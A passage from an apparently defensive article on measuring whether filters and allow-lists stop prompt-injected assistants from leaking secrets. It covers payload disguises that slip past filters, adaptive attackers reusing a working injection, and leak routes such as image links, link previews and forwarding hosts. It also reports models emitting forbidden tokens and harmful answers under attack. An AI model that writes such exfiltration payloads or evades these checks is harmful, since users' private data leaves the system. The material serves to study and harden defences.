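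A second filter, which reversed the known disguises before searching, allowed no leaks in another 120 trials. Dividing three by 120 gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the leak rate per trial. But if the model emitted the token as often as it had without a filter, only about 68 payloads reached the filter, and the upper bound on the filter's miss rate is 4.4%.

Finally, they tried three disguises that the second filter hadn't been written to handle. GPT-4o produced a working payload with only one of them, but it did so in all 20 trials, and the filter missed all 20. The filter's measured miss rate was thus 100% on that disguise, compared with 0% on the forms its makers had anticipated.

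A larger sample wouldn't have solved this problem. If the filter misses one form completely and the test set doesn't contain that form, 370,000 payloads will produce zero misses, just as 68 did. For an attacker who finds the form, q = 1, and at an emission rate of 12.4% the chance of at least one leak reaches 73% after ten attacks. A useful test therefore needs people who try to invent new forms after seeing how the filter responds. Their results should be reported separately, because averaging them with results from easy payloads would hide the weakness.

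### When attempts depend on one another

The formula also assumes that each attack has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before. In Deep and colleagues' long tests, the defences that failed did so abruptly. The attacking program obtained nothing or a harmless phrase for many rounds, and then the score jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round.

The chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt went through 276 rounds, or 2,760 attacks, without a critical leak. The rule of three would then have put the critical leak rate at no more than about one in 900. The next round produced a reply that scored 0.95. After that, the attacker could reuse the message that worked or send close variations, so the earlier limit no longer described the attacks the chatbot would face.

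Rahman and Kim measured how much it helps an attacker to start from an attack that already works. When they replaced one detail in a working page, one group of new versions leaked the token in 10 of 40 trials. Pages written from scratch around the same kind of detail had never leaked it.

Dependence can also make the formula too pessimistic. A filter might have a 1% chance of containing a bug that lets every payload through, and otherwise catch them all. Its expected miss rate is 1%, so with e at 12.4% the formula predicts an almost certain leak within 10,000 attacks. The true chance is about 1%, because the filter misses either every payload or none.

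A simpler limit holds in both situations. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. The chance of any leak is therefore at most N × e × q, provided that e and q are the average rates over the attacks that actually arrive. For the example,

10,000 × 0.124 × 0.0000081 = 1.0%,

which is the tolerance the developer started with. The target of eight in a million thus survives without the assumption of independence. The evidence for it does not, because the rule of three needs independent payloads, and because rates measured before attackers adapt may be far below the rates afterwards.

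### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Since few developers can test at this scale, researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that each prompt has its own probability of producing a given behaviour. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that N prompts produce it at least once is

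1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

A few dangerous prompts can account for most of this risk. If one prompt in a hundred works half the time and the other 99 never work, the average success rate is 0.5%. The true chance of at least one success in those hundred prompts is 50%, but the equal-probability formula gives 39%.

Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows. They estimate p for each prompt in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. For the ten highest scores, they plot the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The points tend to fall near a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test. For example, a test of a thousand prompts can yield an estimate for the worst prompt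 in 100,000.

The forecasts were useful but rough. They covered whether Claude models would give out information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, when made from 1,000 prompts, were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. In the filter example, an underestimate of that size could mean a real risk of 18% where the developer expected 1%. The largest forecasts extended to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, and all the forecasts assumed that later prompts would resemble the tested ones and that attackers wouldn't adapt.

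This approach suits emission rates better than miss rates. A model assigns some probability to a forbidden reply even when it doesn't write one, so the tester can see how close a prompt came to producing it. A filter that searches for text either blocks a payload or passes it, so a long series of blocks contains no near misses to extrapolate from. A classifier that scores each reply might allow a similar forecast, but Jones and colleagues tested only language models.

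*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs fewer samples for a single prompt. The team changes a model's internal numerical values so that it gives harmful replies more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose the altered model writes a forbidden link in one reply out of ten, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write those same replies. The estimate for the original is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The team could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no failures.

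Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one reply per prompt can miss many harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when the software always took the most probable token. When the team sampled 10,000 replies per question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. Even innocent rewording of a question changed the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. Their method requires access to the model's internal values, which an outside tester of a commercial model doesn't have.

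*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model fails from its replies alone. The software generates random prompts, keeps, for example, the 10% that came closest to the failure, searches near those for prompts that come closer still, and repeats. If three such steps lead to a set of prompts where half produce the failure, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. The team used this method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4, with as few as 200 prompts. But they measured only very long and repetitive replies, which have an obvious scale of severity, and they warn that the results hold for their artificial prompts and don't estimate how often the failure occurs in real use.

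Real traffic gives more realistic failure rates but contains few rare events. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reruns samples of past conversations on a new model to predict how often it will misbehave after release. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, this method predicted the rate better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. The method did not clearly beat the assumption that the rate would stay the same. Eshra and colleagues point out that such simulations become less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer.

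An average failure rate over ordinary traffic can also hide the fact that failures are concentrated in certain inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated many versions of school arithmetic problems by changing details such as the numbers, and found that a small set of versions caused a disproportionate share of the errors. Its software learns which versions these are and samples them more often. An attacker could also search for inputs that often cause errors, and would then use them every time.

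Even producing good examples of rare behaviour remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods that train a model to generate realistic samples of an unwanted behaviour. None of the earlier methods beat the simplest one, which samples the original model until the behaviour appears and then trains on those samples. The tester still needs many samples from the original model before she can reproduce the behaviour easily.

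### The harmless replies a filter blocks

A filter that blocked every reply would have a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate means little without the false-positive rate. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a filter would block 1,000 of every million harmless replies. Each time, a user would lose all or part of an answer for no benefit.

False alarms also make real attacks harder to notice. Suppose a model gives a million harmless replies and also faces 100 attacks, 12 of which make it emit a payload. Even if the filter catches all 12, someone reviewing the blocked replies will see more than 80 false alarms for each real attack. This ratio depends on how common attacks are, so it can be this high even when both error rates are low.

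Making a filter stricter usually lowers the share of harmful replies it misses and raises the share of harmless replies it flags. A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by removing only the suspicious link and showing the rest of the reply, and the user loses less if the picture was optional. A classifier also takes time to run. The one in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* added about a second to each reply and is off by default.

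The rule of three applies to harmless replies as well. To support a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, a filter has to process 3,000 of them without blocking any. These should include difficult cases, such as replies to users who want a picture or replies that discuss how image links work. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that their false-positive rate of zero was almost guaranteed, because the secret was an artificial string that never appears in ordinary text. They suggest a harder test in which the secret is an ordinary phrase, or in which the agent sometimes has a good reason to send it to a second host.

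### What an allow-list has to prove

Unlike a filter that stops all but eight payloads in a million, an allow-list can support the claim that no output can make the system contact a host that isn't on the list. Whether that claim is true depends on how the software is built, and sampling is a poor way to find out. If a tester sends 370,000 image links to the chat window and the list blocks them all, she still doesn't know whether link previews bypass the list.

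The developer first has to identify every way that output can leave the system. For an assistant, these could include images, link previews, addresses that the model opens, tool calls, and messages that another program will display. She then has to show, from the code or the network settings, that nothing can leave by any of these routes without being checked against the list of allowed hosts. Trying one request to an unlisted host on each route is a sensible test of that reasoning, but can't replace it.

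A network rule on the developer's server can't stop an image request from the user's browser, and a browser rule can't stop a tool that runs on the server, so neither covers every route. *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis of a leak from a deployed assistant, recommends using both. It lists a gap in the network rules among the steps that made the leak possible. In its comparison of defences, a check that allowed only certain Markdown and JSON failed to stop the image from loading automatically.

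The inventory has to cover the permitted hosts as well, since one that forwards data defeats the list, as Bing did for Copilot.

Summers and colleagues call a destination allow-list sufficient against leaks when the user's trusted request names the destination. This comes from their guidance to a model that writes security rules, so it is a design argument and not a test result. It seems sound for a request such as "send this to my accountant", as long as the software takes the address from the user's request or contacts and not from a web page. Their software also blocks every message if it can't process a rule, so a badly written rule interrupts legitimate work but doesn't give an attacker a way to leak data. An evaluator should check that any allow-list also blocks messages when it fails.

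The developer can't claim a risk lower than the chance she sees that her inventory is missing a route attackers would find. If she puts that chance at 5%, she can't claim a 1% risk, however well the list works on the routes she knows. Searching for missing routes will then do more good than testing the known ones again. She also has to repeat the work whenever the product gains a new tool, a new host or another way to display output.

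### Figures an evaluator should report

Readers need the counts behind the report's percentages to check whether a control is sufficient. The last two rows of the table apply to allow-lists, and the others apply to filters that inspect content.

| Figure | What to count or state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Emission rate | Attacks in which the model wrote the payload, divided by all attacks, with the model and prompt named | A resistant model makes a weak filter look strong |
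| Payloads tested | Different payloads that reached the filter, grouped by form | Readers divide by attacks and get too low a bound |
| Misses and upper bound | The number missed and the 95% upper bound, even when the number is zero | Readers take zero misses for a zero miss rate |
| Results on new forms | Misses on payloads that the filter's makers had not seen | The test measures only what they anticipated |
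| Results under adaptation | Successes by number of attempts, with the best attack shown separately | An average hides the attack that works |
| Assumed attacks and tolerance | N, the period it covers, and the accepted chance of a leak | Nobody can say what miss rate is low enough |
| False-positive rate | Harmless replies blocked, divided by all harmless replies tested, with difficult cases included | A filter can look safe because it blocks too much |
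| Output routes | Every route, and the code or setting that sends it through the list | One overlooked route bypasses the control |
| Permitted hosts | Who can use each host, read what it receives, or make it forward a request | Data leaves through a host on the list |
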